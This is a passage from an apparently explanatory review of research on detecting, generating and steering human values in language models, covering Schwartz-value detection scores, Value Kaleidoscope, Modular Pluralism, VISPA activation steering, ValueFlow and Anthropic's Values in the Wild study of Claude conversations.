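|---|---|
| DeBERTa, sentence only | 0.311 |
| DeBERTa with the two previous sentences and their value labels | 0.318 |
| DeBERTa with word counts from LIWC, a psychological dictionary | 0.320 |
| DeBERTa behind a gate | 0.313 |
| Average of three DeBERTa models | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, with 20 examples and a gate | 0.238 |

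The gate is a separate classifier that first estimates the probability that a sentence expresses any value. If that probability is below 0.10, the program sets all 19 answers to no. The gated system did no better than plain DeBERTa and worse than DeBERTa with word counts, even though half the sentences are neutral. A gate removes some false alarms, but it also removes every correct label from the sentences it wrongly rejects. For example, if the gate lets through 90% of the sentences about humility and the value detector recognises half of those, together they find 45% of the sentences about humility.

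The follow-up used Schwartz's broader categories, such as openness to change and conservation, as gates. For example, a sentence could get the label "stimulation" only if the program had also detected openness to change. These gates often lowered the score. The broad categories were themselves hard to detect, with a macro-F1 of about 0.58 even for the easiest pair of opposites.

In many of the errors, the model confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle. For example, it might label a sentence about respecting the law "conformity: rules" when the annotators had chosen "security: societal". That counts as two errors, a false alarm and a miss. Yeste and Rosso suggest weighting errors by distance on the circle, but this would not help anyone who needs to know which of two neighbouring values a text expresses.

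### Context, definitions and model size

A single sentence may not contain enough evidence to detect a value. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (May 2026), Yeste and Rosso tested three possible remedies on the same corpus: more of the surrounding document, explanations of the values, and larger models.

For the explanations, the researchers prepared 58 short passages that define the values, give advice on labelling or contrast values that are easy to confuse. According to one passage, a sentence about keeping families or neighbourhoods safe is more likely to express personal security, while a sentence about defending the country is more likely to express societal security. In a step called retrieval, a program compares embeddings to find the two passages closest to the text and adds them to the model's input. They trained the two DeBERTa models on labelled sentences, while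 the three large language models worked from instructions alone.

| Model (parameters) | Sentence | Sentence + retrieval | Document | Document + retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base (184 million) | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (435 million) | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
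| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

Adding the document as input raised the scores of the trained models, which could learn how to use it, and lowered the scores of the others. Even for the trained models, the effect was mixed. When the document changed DeBERTa-v3-base's labels for a sentence, the new labels were exactly right 25% of the time and replaced exactly right labels 18% of the time.

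Retrieval raised the average score of every model. To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced the two retrieved passages with two random ones from the same collection. With document input, random passages barely helped Gemma, so its gain depended on the passages being relevant to the sentence. DeBERTa-v3-base scored 0.311 with random passages and 0.314 with retrieved ones, a negligible difference. The same 58 passages had appeared repeatedly during its training, and it apparently learned from them what the labels mean.

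These gains are less impressive given that, in the earlier study, a slightly different DeBERTa model with other training settings had already scored 0.311 on the same test sentences without the document or definitions. The May experiments tested each addition on only one set-up, so they don't show whether it would improve a better-tuned one.

The table also doesn't show that large language models are bad at this task. The three models come from different families, so they differ in more than size. They are also old and were tested without labelled examples. Yeste and Rosso call these scores a floor and say that a few examples in the prompt might change the ranking.

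Humility, "self-direction: thought" and "conformity: interpersonal" scored below 0.18 F1 under every condition. Rarity explains only part of this, because hedonism scored higher than "conformity: interpersonal" despite being rarer in the test set. "Conformity: interpersonal" is the value that most directly supports lying about the poem, so these systems would often miss it in a text that defends the lie.

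### Whose value is it?

One test sentence reports a minister's argument that immigration is needed to sustain living standards. The annotators labelled the sentence "security: societal". This value is presumably the minister's, and the journalist who wrote the sentence may not share it.

A value label for a news sentence often doesn't show who holds the value or who acted against it. In the invented sentence "The minister said that border guards had ignored a court order," the minister appeals to obedience to the law, the guards violated it, and the reporter takes no position. The label "Conformity: rules" is correct for this sentence, but it doesn't distinguish these three positions.

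One solution is to label events and the people in them. In *MOKA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) annotated 5,494 "moral events" in 474 US news articles, using moral foundations instead of Schwartz's values. Each event has an agent, who acts, and a patient, who is affected. In one example, a court invalidates the Defense of Marriage Act. The annotators labelled this event as care and fairness towards same-sex couples, although "invalidated" sounds harmful. The sentence never mentions these couples, so a reader has to know whom the law concerned.

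The researchers trained a system, also called MOKA, to extract this structure. It looks up moral words and similar moral situations before it answers. Even when the researchers pointed out the event, its best versions named the agent exactly in about 50% of cases and the patient in about 32%. The system saw only the headline, the sentence and its two neighbours, which must have made unmentioned patients harder to identify. GPT-3.5, the comparison model, got 20% of the patients right when given a few examples. Current models would probably do better, but patients are harder to identify than agents because the text often leaves them out.

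The human annotations also showed a pattern that sentence labels would have hidden. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets all reported more events in which someone on the right harmed someone on the left than the reverse. Because people made these annotations, the system's errors do not affect the finding. Zhang and colleagues read it as a sign of selective reporting. To establish that, they would also have to know which events the outlets could have reported, because the side that holds power has more opportunities to affect the other.

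*Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEVU, a benchmark that links values to individual actors in the news. It uses the 54 specific values behind the 2023 task, which are based on Schwartz's. NEVU divides 2,865 news articles into small events, groups of related events, and whole articles. A model receives one of these units and the name of an actor, and must list the values that the actor's described conduct or situation supports or contradicts. For example, if a factory dumps waste in a river and residents sue, the correct answer is that the factory contradicts the protection of nature and the residents support it.

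Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.40, the highest among models given only instructions. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, from 0.06 to 0.44. Gemini reversed a value's direction in only about 2% of cases, so its errors were mainly missing or extra values.

These scores call for some caution because language models produced most of the labels, and fine-tuning on such data partly teaches a model to label as other language models do. Several models proposed values for each actor. Strong agreement among them settled 46% of the final labels, a further model check settled 45%, and people decided the remaining 9%. People who later reviewed a sample judged about 84% of the value labels correct.

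Naming the actor also doesn't fully show whose value it is, because a NEVU label describes how an article portrays someone's conduct, which is weak evidence of what that person values. The factory's manager may care about rivers but have had no money for a filter.

### Counting values in a corpus and judging a person

Yeste and Rosso intend their detectors for research on large collections of text and advise against using them to profile individuals or moderate content. The scores support that advice, because a detector with a precision and recall of about one third would get about two of every three labels wrong and miss about two of every three values present. Scores are higher for the common values, but a single label is still not reliable enough to use without reading the sentence.

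A detector that makes many errors can still show which group of texts expresses a value more often, if its error rates are similar across the groups. Suppose newspapers A and B each have 10,000 sentences, of which 800 in A and 400 in B express societal security. A detector finds 60% of these sentences and wrongly flags 3% of the others. It flags 756 sentences in A and 528 in B, which understates the difference but gets the order right. Now suppose that A expresses the value less openly, so the detector finds only 30% of its cases. The count for A falls to 516, and B appears to express the value more often. Researchers can guard against this by labelling a random sample from each newspaper by hand and measuring the detector's error rates separately.

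Detection errors distort counts of rare values more than counts of common ones. If 20 of 10,000 sentences express humility and a detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest, it produces about 50 false alarms, more than twice the number of real cases. Poor detection of rare values also limits the use of detectors to check a chatbot's replies for missing values. A detector trained on this corpus would be worst at recognizing several of the less common values, such as humility and tolerance, so it could report them as missing when they are present.

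When a detector is used to judge one person's values, collecting more of that person's sentences averages out random errors, but not a consistent misreading of their style. Even with perfect labels, we would only know how often the person mentions each value. A politician may talk about security all week because journalists keep asking about it, and never mention what she cares about most.

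## Generating the values that bear on a situation

Given a situation, some systems generate values that people might weigh, or use values to shape a model's answer. A value detector would find little to label in "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", because the phrase describes an act without saying what anyone values. But a person deciding whether to tell the lie would think of honesty and the friend's happiness, and these systems try to supply such considerations. This is closer to Overton pluralism than detection is, because a list of values on both sides of a question gives a writer much of what they need to present each side. But the values no longer come from something a person wrote, so it matters who or what chose them.

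### How Value Kaleidoscope makes a list

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang et al., 2023) presents a dataset, ValuePrism, and a model trained on it, Kaleido. The researchers started with 1.3 million queries that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that made moral judgements about short descriptions of acts. They removed queries that did not describe an action or were unrelated to morality, along with most of the toxic and sexual ones, and kept 31,000 situations. These reflect the kinds of questions people like to test a moral chatbot with. The largest cluster contains 732 situations about stealing bread to relieve hunger, while 62 situations are about lying to friends, mostly to spare their feelings.

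GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation. The prompt defined values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as claims against others, and duties as obligations that hold whether or not one wants to meet them. GPT-4 had to explain each item briefly and state its valence, meaning whether it supports the act, opposes it or could do either. This produced 218,000 items, about seven per situation, and cost $1,043.80.

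Training a smaller model on a larger one's output is called distillation. The researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model with 3 billion parameters, to do four tasks:

| Task | Question about the lie | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | What might someone consider? | Honesty; the friend's well-being |
| Relevance | Is honesty relevant? Is economic well-being? | Yes; no |
| Valence | Does honesty support the lie? Does the friend's well-being? | Opposes; supports |
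| Explanation | How does honesty bear on the lie? | The truth may be better even if it hurts |

The relevance labels in the training data came from GPT-4's lists, not from human annotators. An item counted as relevant to a situation if GPT-4 had listed it for that situation, and as irrelevant if it came from GPT-4's list for a different one.

To make a list for a new situation, the system first generates 100 candidates. It scores their relevance and drops those below a threshold. It then goes through the rest from most to least relevant, keeping an item only if its wording and embedding are not too similar to those of an item it has already kept. With invented scores, a few of the candidates for the lie might fare like this:

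| Candidate | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value: honesty | 0.98 | kept |
| Value: friend's well-being | 0.96 | kept |
| Value: truthfulness | 0.93 | dropped as a repeat of honesty |
| Duty: duty to be honest | 0.90 | kept |
| Value: economic well-being | 0.03 | dropped as irrelevant |

The system keeps the duty to be honest because it compares duties only with other duties. Lower relevance thresholds give longer lists. For the defaults, the researchers chose the settings whose lists best matched GPT-4's on a validation set.

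### What people thought of the lists

Three crowdworkers checked each item GPT-4 generated for about 3,000 of the situations. All three approved 91% of the items, and all three accepted the valence of 87%. The standard was lenient, since an item passed if it was relevant, coherent and something a person could reasonably think, even if the crowdworker disagreed with it.

The crowdworkers also barely agreed on which items were bad. Individually, they approved 97% of the items. If three people each approved 97% independently, all three would approve 0.97³ ≈ 91% by chance, so kappa was only 0.04. Sorensen and colleagues correctly point out that kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. The result is good evidence that few of the items are absurd, but we can't use it to identify them.

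Next, the researchers compared Kaleido with GPT-4 on 200 new situations. Two people saw each pair of lists, without explanations or valences, and chose the better one. The table shows how often each system beat GPT-4, in per cent:

| System | Items per list | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| Kaleido, longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |
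| Kaleido, shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| Kaleido without the relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Similar model that writes the list in one go | 6.8 | 42.5 | 37.9 | 40.0 |

The small model surprisingly beat GPT-4, the much larger model it learned from, probably partly because its lists were longer. GPT-4 gave only 7.0 items on average, and people preferred longer lists even when asked which was more *accurate*, although each added item could be wrong. The researchers could have asked GPT-4 for longer lists too. The relevance filter seems to help, because at about 11 items per list the filtered version won more often than the unfiltered one.

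Crowdworkers also accepted 92.0% of Kaleido's valence labels, compared with 93.1% of GPT-4's. Kaleido's relevance scores matched people's judgments less well. Eighteen people judged the relevance of each of 700 items, and the share who called an item relevant correlated at only 0.30 with Kaleido's score. This is unsurprising, because the score estimates whether GPT-4 would have listed the item, which is only a rough guide to whether people would think of it.

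### Contrasting values and disagreement

Kaleido's scores can also produce a verdict on an act *a*:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

For each item *v* on the list, R is its relevance and V its valence. Suppose the list for the lie contains the friend's well-being (relevance 1.0, supports), honesty (1.0, opposes) and trust (0.5, opposes). Support adds up to 1.0 and opposition to 1.5, so 40% of the total weight favours the lie. (This simplifies Kaleido's valences, which are probabilities and include "either".) A user who gives no weight to honesty can set its relevance to zero. Support then outweighs opposition by 1.0 to 0.5, and the user can see that removing honesty changed the verdict.

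The researchers suspected that people would disagree more about an act when the values that bear on it conflict. They measured this conflict with entropy, which is 0 when all the weight is on one side and, with two options, reaches 1 when the weight is evenly split. For the lie, the entropy is −(0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6) ≈ 0.97. For "stealing candy from a baby", it would be close to 0, because every item that Kaleido listed opposed the act.

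In tests on two datasets, Kaleido's entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous scenarios and controversial judgements, although the model was not trained to predict ambiguity or controversy. MoralChoice has 687 moral scenarios of low ambiguity and 680 of high ambiguity. Social Chemistry includes crowdworkers' estimates of what share of people would agree with a moral judgement. The Social Chemistry result is indirect evidence because these estimates are guesses about other people's views. Even so, entropy could help decide when a chatbot should present several views instead of one.

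A system that looks for values on both sides could invent a case for something indefensible. To check for this false balance, the researchers wrote ten plainly bad situations, such as genocide and neglecting one's child, and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido generated nothing in favour of the bad acts or against the good ones. The researchers rightly call this limited evidence, since the twenty cases were chosen to be easy.

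### Whose values GPT-4 listed

To find out whether GPT-4's items suited some groups better than others, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people, targeting marginalised groups where they could. The participants gave 31,000 judgements on 683 items from 100 situations. They said whether they agreed with each item and whether the list was missing anything from their perspective. On average, they agreed with 81% of the items. The researchers compared participants by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education. Two of the 32 statistical tests had p-values below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

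This doesn't show that the dataset represents all these groups equally well. A test can miss a real difference when a group is small, and the sample included 228 Christians but only three Hindus and two Muslims. The study could also easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points between conservatives and liberals, although those groups were larger. The 45 conservatives agreed with 80.0% of the items and the 102 liberals with 82.6%, but judging by the standard errors, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way.

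Two groups can also have the same average while agreeing with different items, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Sixteen of 17 liberals, but only seven of 17 conservatives, agreed that a duty to protect life includes giving food and shelter to a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851. All 13 conservatives, but only 13 of 22 liberals, agreed that social norms may create a duty to hug someone. The researchers picked out these items because the gaps were unusually large, so chance has probably exaggerated them.

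Most importantly, people can agree with a list that is incomplete. Participants reported a missing perspective about 30% of the time, whereas the crowdworkers in the earlier check had suggested a missing item only 0.35% of the time. Many participants wrote only "yes" or a remark such as "do what is correct", so the 30% is not a count of missing values. Still, the difference shows that the 0.35% figure is weak evidence of completeness. Everyone in the study was also based in the United States.

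Because Kaleido is distilled from GPT-4, omissions in GPT-4's lists of values are hard to correct later. If GPT-4 rarely listed family honour, for example, Kaleido's training data would seldom include it, and Kaleido would seldom generate it. Even when Kaleido did, the relevance filter might discard it, because the filter was trained on the same lists. People who rate the finished lists may not notice what is missing.

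The researchers took 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found counterparts in ValuePrism for 97.5% of them. Some matches are loose. For example, they paired the entitlement to a social and international order that realises everyone's rights with "the right to freedom". Even so, this test is a better way to find gaps than asking people whether they approve of what ValuePrism already contains, because it starts from a list that GPT-4 did not write. A similar test for values could use lists written by members of the groups concerned.

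### Models of communities as advisers

A list of values is not yet an answer to anyone's question. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) does without a list and gives a main model a set of advisers instead. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news media and social media. They call the results community models. When someone asks about the poem, each community model writes a comment. The main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

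- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all six comments in one reply.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects a requested attribute, such as a political party or a value, and bases its reply on that comment.
- For distributional pluralism, it answers the question once with each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, giving each community a weight.

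Suppose three communities make up 30%, 40% and 30% of a population. If the main model's probability of approving the lie is 0.8 with the first community's comment, 0.5 with the second's and 0.2 with the third's, the weighted average is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.50.

The main model needs no further training, so the method also works with closed models that give access to their token probabilities. The baselines were the main model alone, the main model with an instruction to reflect diverse values, and the main model with advice from only the most suitable community model. With ChatGPT as the main model, the results were:

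| Kind of pluralism | Measure | Best baseline | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Share of listed values that the reply covers | about 19% | 29% |
| Steerable | Accuracy in saying whether a given value supports an act, opposes it or could do either | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Distributional | Jensen–Shannon distance from national poll answers (lower is better) | 0.390 | 0.316 |

These are clear improvements, but a reply that covers 29% of the listed values still misses most of them. The list comes from ValuePrism, so the Overton test measures how many of GPT-4's values a reply covers, and the steerable test measures agreement with GPT-4's valence labels. A reply would get no credit for raising a good consideration that is missing from GPT-4's list. Only the distributional test in the table compares the system with what people said.

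The main model also leaves out much of the advice, so adding a community model doesn't guarantee that its community's views reach the user. Across all the main models tested, the final replies reflected only 51% of the community models' comments, according to a program that checks whether one text implies another. About a third of the sentences in the replies matched no comment.

Whoever picks the training texts decides whose values the system represents. The default texts come mainly from the United States and other Western countries, and the match with poll answers improved by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria. The researchers then trained an extra model for each continent on descriptions of cultural norms. Adding the Asian model reduced the distance from poll answers in Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and adding the African one reduced it by 6.7% for Nigeria and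 Kenya. With the political and continental models together, ChatGPT's coverage of the listed values rose from 29% to 38%. The modular design has the advantage that developers can add a neglected group without retraining the rest, although a single model for all of Asia represents anyone there only crudely.

### Activating values inside a model

In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) return to an explicit list of values. It has 31: Schwartz's original ten, six dimensions from research on culture, seven moral theories, four items from AI safety, and face, karma, honour and spirituality. They included the last four to broaden a list that otherwise draws mostly on Western research. For each prompt, a program scores how strongly the text implies each value and keeps the top six. A model then writes a comment for each, and a main model combines the comments in much the same three ways as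 in Modular Pluralism.

VISPA produces these comments with activation steering rather than by telling the model which value to express. Activation steering changes a model's internal state while the model writes but leaves its weights unchanged. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a vector, called an activation. To find a direction for honesty, for example, one can collect pairs of responses to the same scenarios, where one response expresses honesty and the other avoids or opposes it, and compare their activations.

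VISPA's default version trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of response apart:

P = σ(w · h + b)

Here, h is the activation, w and b are the probe's learned parameters, and σ converts any number into a probability. P rises fastest in the direction of w, so the system uses the unit vector v = w/‖w‖ as the direction for the value. It then replaces h with h + εv, where ε is the smallest change that raises P to a set threshold.

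This example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. Let w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖ = 5 and v = (0.6, 0.8), and let b = 0. If h = (−0.6, 0.2), then w · h = −1.0 and P ≈ 0.27. A threshold of 0.90 requires w · h to be about 2.2. Each unit of ε adds ‖w‖ = 5 to w · h, so ε = (2.2 + 1.0)/5 = 0.64, and the new activation is about (−0.22, 0.71). If the activation had already met the threshold, ε would be 0. Setting ε this way changes the activation no more than necessary, because pushing the model too hard can make its writing repetitive or meaningless.

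The system steers towards one value per comment because combining several directions in one response makes the output unstable and weakens each value. Llama 3 8B, whose activations are accessible, writes the comments, but the main model can again be closed.

Zheng and colleagues compared VISPA with Modular Pluralism and Ethos, a system from *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) that prompts a model to answer in several roles. The first two rows below are from a test on health questions, and the others are from the datasets that *Modular Pluralism* used.

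| Test and main model | Model alone | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton coverage, health, ChatGPT | 26.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| Overton coverage, health, Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| Overton coverage, general, Llama 2 13B | – | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Steerable accuracy, general, Llama 2 13B | – | 34.5% | 37.7% | 37.3% |
| Distributional distance, general, Llama 2 13B (lower is better) | – | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

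On health questions, VISPA covered more values than the unaided main model for all seven models tested, and more than Ethos for five. Modular Pluralism did worse than the unaided model for six of the seven, probably because its models, which were trained on political news and Reddit, contribute little on medical decisions. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to be the reason, because *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* ran Modular Pluralism with its official code and settings.

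The baseline for VISPA's biggest apparent success, the distributional result on the general datasets, is suspicious. *Modular Pluralism* reported distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 on these datasets with the same main model, roughly half the baseline's 0.56 in the new comparison. Zheng and colleagues used samples of the data, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. VISPA's 0.25 would not be a clear improvement on the original figures.

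They also tested whether choosing values to suit the prompt matters. I averaged their results on health questions over six main models:

| Values used | Overton coverage | Steerable accuracy | Distributional distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at random | 34.7% | 48.3% | 0.27 |
| Schwartz's ten every time | 36.3% | 50.4% | 0.25 |
| Six selected for the prompt | 36.7% | 51.1% | 0.23 |

Selecting the values improves coverage only slightly over using six random ones, perhaps because any six different prompts yield varied comments that touch on many considerations. The selected values are still more useful than random ones to people who want to know why a reply contains the views it does.

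One of the paper's examples shows what the 31 values miss. The prompt is about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. The reference answer lists protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. Most of VISPA's values are much more abstract than the reference values, and none refers to property or the environment.

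Including a value in the list also doesn't mean that the system will use it, because a relevance program selects which of the researchers' chosen values shape each answer. In the Overton tests, harmfulness was among the top six for 66% of prompts, spirituality for 2.5%, face for 0.8% and ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity, for 0.7%. Some prompts have nothing to do with spirituality, but the program learned from existing English text and may also be poor at recognising when a situation involves face or ubuntu.

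### Measuring and setting the strength of a value

All these systems treat a value as something a reply either expresses or doesn't. But a user may want a model to value honesty strongly and tradition only slightly. ValueFlow, from Kim and colleagues, measures and adjusts the strength of each value.

The earlier finding that language models rank texts more consistently than they rate them is the basis of the measurement. For each value, the researchers collected 10,000 texts and had language models compare them, mostly in pairs, by how strongly they support the value. They then gave each text a score θ such that

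P(A ranks above B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 73% of the comparisons. The researchers chose the scores that best fitted all the observed rankings and rescaled them to run from −10 to 10. To score a new reply, a judge model ranks it alongside five reference texts with known scores, then repeats this with other sets of references. If a reply about the poem ranks above texts with benevolence scores of −8, −4 and 1 but below texts with 5 and 9, its score lies between 1 and 5. The researchers fitted each value's scale separately, so a 5 for benevolence is not comparable with a 5 for security.

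In a study with 25 evaluators, the scores in this database differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average. Scores that language models assigned directly were off by 2.1 to 4.2 points.

The researchers then tried to steer ten models on 32 values, mainly by prompting them to respond as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects each one. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 changed their answers most, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence. The effect also depended on the value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, and hedonism was easier to strengthen than to weaken. Newer models may respond differently, but there is no reason to expect all values to be equally adjustable.

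Combining values was harder. When the researchers set five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the result, and values that the model should have rejected usually only became weaker. For instance, a model told to value universalism strongly and reject benevolence strongly ended up roughly neutral on benevolence. This is a problem for steerable pluralism because real people combine values in unusual ways. If a model were steered this way to represent someone who cares about humanity but not about her neighbours, it would tend to overstate her concern for her neighbours and make her values seem more conventional than they are.

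ValueFlow's main test of steerable pluralism used US survey questions. ValueFlow estimated the strength of each value for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the data and put these value profiles into the prompt. The model then predicted each group's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 56.6% with only the group's name to 59.1% with the value profile, compared with 39.3% for Modular Pluralism. For Phi-4, it rose from 51.2% to 55.7%, although accuracy for regional groups fell. The test does not measure Overton or distributional pluralism, since a model can predict every group's most common answer without representing the minority views within any group.

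Kim and colleagues also tried activation steering and found that it gave only limited control. This seems to conflict with VISPA's results, but the two systems have different requirements. VISPA needs six different comments for a main model to rewrite, while ValueFlow needs a reply that expresses a value at a chosen strength, which is much more demanding. Activation steering may be good enough to produce variety but not precise enough to represent a particular person.

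ValueFlow's 32 values come from academic theories and include Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, duties in the tradition of the philosopher W. D. Ross, and rights as classified by the jurist Karel Vasak. For everyday use, the researchers added 407 values, rights and duties in plain language. Kaleido generated candidates for these additions and people revised them, so some of the options ValueFlow users choose from derive from the lists that GPT-4 wrote for ValuePrism.

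## Extracting values from conversations with an AI model

The systems described so far use fixed lists of values, or texts and situations that researchers chose. In open-ended extraction, a model identifies the values in a text without a preset list. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied this method to several hundred thousand real conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, to learn which values Claude expresses when people use it.

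### From a conversation to value names

The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro users between 18 and 25 February 2025. About 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated each conversation on a four-level scale from purely objective ("What's the capital of France?") to purely subjective ("Should I become a vegetarian?"). The researchers kept the conversations in the two most subjective levels, which left 308,210 (44.0%).

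"Subjective" is a broad category here, since it includes questions about how to scale a database. Conflicts between values are much rarer. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Only 92 asked for advice, and 23 of those involved values from different quarters of Schwartz's circle. This count is conservative because it omits conflicts in other kinds of request or later in a conversation.

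Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in each subjective conversation. Suppose a user writes that her friend's poem is bad, that being kind matters most to her, and that she wants help with a message saying she loved it. Claude suggests praising one image that works and offering to go through the rest together, since friends often notice false praise. The prompts might give these results:

| What the prompt asks for | Possible output |
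|---|---|
| Values the user states explicitly | kindness |
| Values Claude states or demonstrates | kindness, honesty, tact |
| How Claude responds to the user's values | reframing |
| Task | write to a friend about her poem |

Claude gets the label "honesty" without using the word because its advice steers the user away from a lie. The user probably values the friendship too, but the prompt for labeling users' values counts only those they state outright. The researchers chose this stricter rule to protect users' privacy.

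No human read the sampled conversations. The analysis used *Clio* (2024), an Anthropic tool that uses language models to summarise how people use Claude. The models leave out private details, the tool discards anything that appears in only one or a few conversations, and a model checks the rest for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that private details can still leak from Clio's summaries. Because of these safeguards, Huang and colleagues saw only totals and could relate only two attributes at a time. To study users' values, Claude's values and response types together, they had to collect a second sample of 1.5 million conversations and sort it by response type first.

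### Grouping 3,307 names

The prompts produced 3,307 names for Claude's values and 2,483 for users' values. Some are near-synonyms, such as "technical competence" and "technical excellence". To organise Claude's values, a program computes an embedding of each name and groups similar names with k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups around their averages. A language model proposes broader categories and merges those that overlap. The program then assigns each name to the best-fitting category, renames the categories to suit their contents and repeats the process on these categories to form the next level.

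The researchers asked for five categories at the top and equal ratios between levels. Each level should then be (5/3,307)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115 times the size of the one below, which gives about 380, 44 and 5 categories. The actual counts were 266, 26 and 5, presumably because the model merged some categories. The researchers reviewed every category and rewrote unclear names.

The five top-level categories are practical values (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic values, which concern knowledge (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). The researchers chose the number five in advance, so the hierarchy is not evidence that Claude's values naturally fall into five groups.

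### Did people accept the labels?

Six annotators checked the filter on 90 conversations and the other prompts on 80, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The filter correctly classified 97.8% of conversations as subjective or objective. The annotators accepted the output for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases, for users' values in 93.8% and for response types in 90.0%.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the annotators reviewed the model's labels instead of labeling the conversations independently. They thought of values they would have named, then judged whether the model's list covered them and its reasoning made sense. An annotator can accept "tact" for the reply about the poem even if she would have written "diplomacy" or nothing at all. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure whether the annotators agreed with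 one another.

One of the paper's WildChat examples also suggests that the labels for response types are unreliable. A user asked a chatbot to write that Islamic law forbids currency trading. The chatbot twice declined to take a position and explained that scholars disagree. The prompt defines any refusal as "strong resistance", but the model labeled the response "neutral acknowledgment".

### The most common values

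| Value | Share of subjective conversations in which Claude expressed it | Share in which users expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 23.4% | at most 1.0% |
| professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| transparency | 17.4% | at most 1.0% |
| clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

The model found values for Claude in nearly every conversation, four on average, but none for the user in 54.9% of conversations. Huang and colleagues say that Claude concentrates on a few values, while users' values are more diverse. This difference is partly an artefact, because they prompted the model to count values that Claude implied but only values that users stated.

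Many of these labels describe competent work, not values in Schwartz's sense. In another WildChat example, a chatbot shortened product titles for an online shop. The model labelled this as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. When a second prompt asked only for values the chatbot had stated, the answer was "none". The labels for users' values have a similar problem. "Authenticity" came up most often when people wanted marketing copy, fiction or job applications, so it may often describe how they wanted the text to sound.

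The researchers considered leaving out this baseline helpfulness but kept it because it makes up so much of what Claude expresses. Helpfulness, transparency and thoroughness varied least from task to task, which they compare with Schwartz's claim that values hold across situations. But consistent helpfulness may reflect a role more than values, as it does when a shop assistant helps every customer.

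### How values change with the task

Rarer values are more informative because they depend on the task. Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" unusually often in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics.

To find such associations, the researchers compared the observed number of conversations that combine a value and a task, O, with the number E expected if the two were unrelated:

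r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂))

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the data with that value and with that task. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations express the value "healthy boundaries" and 200 are about relationships. By chance, we would expect 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 conversations to have both. If 30 do, r = (30 − 2) / √(2 × 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 20. The researchers counted any r above 4.33 as significant, a high threshold that allows for the thousands of comparisons they made.

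They also mistakenly treat r as a measure of the strength of an association. With ten times as many conversations and the same proportions, r in this example would rise to about 64, although the value would still be 15 times as common as expected. A high r is strong evidence that an association exists, but it doesn't measure the association's size.

### Support, reframing and resistance

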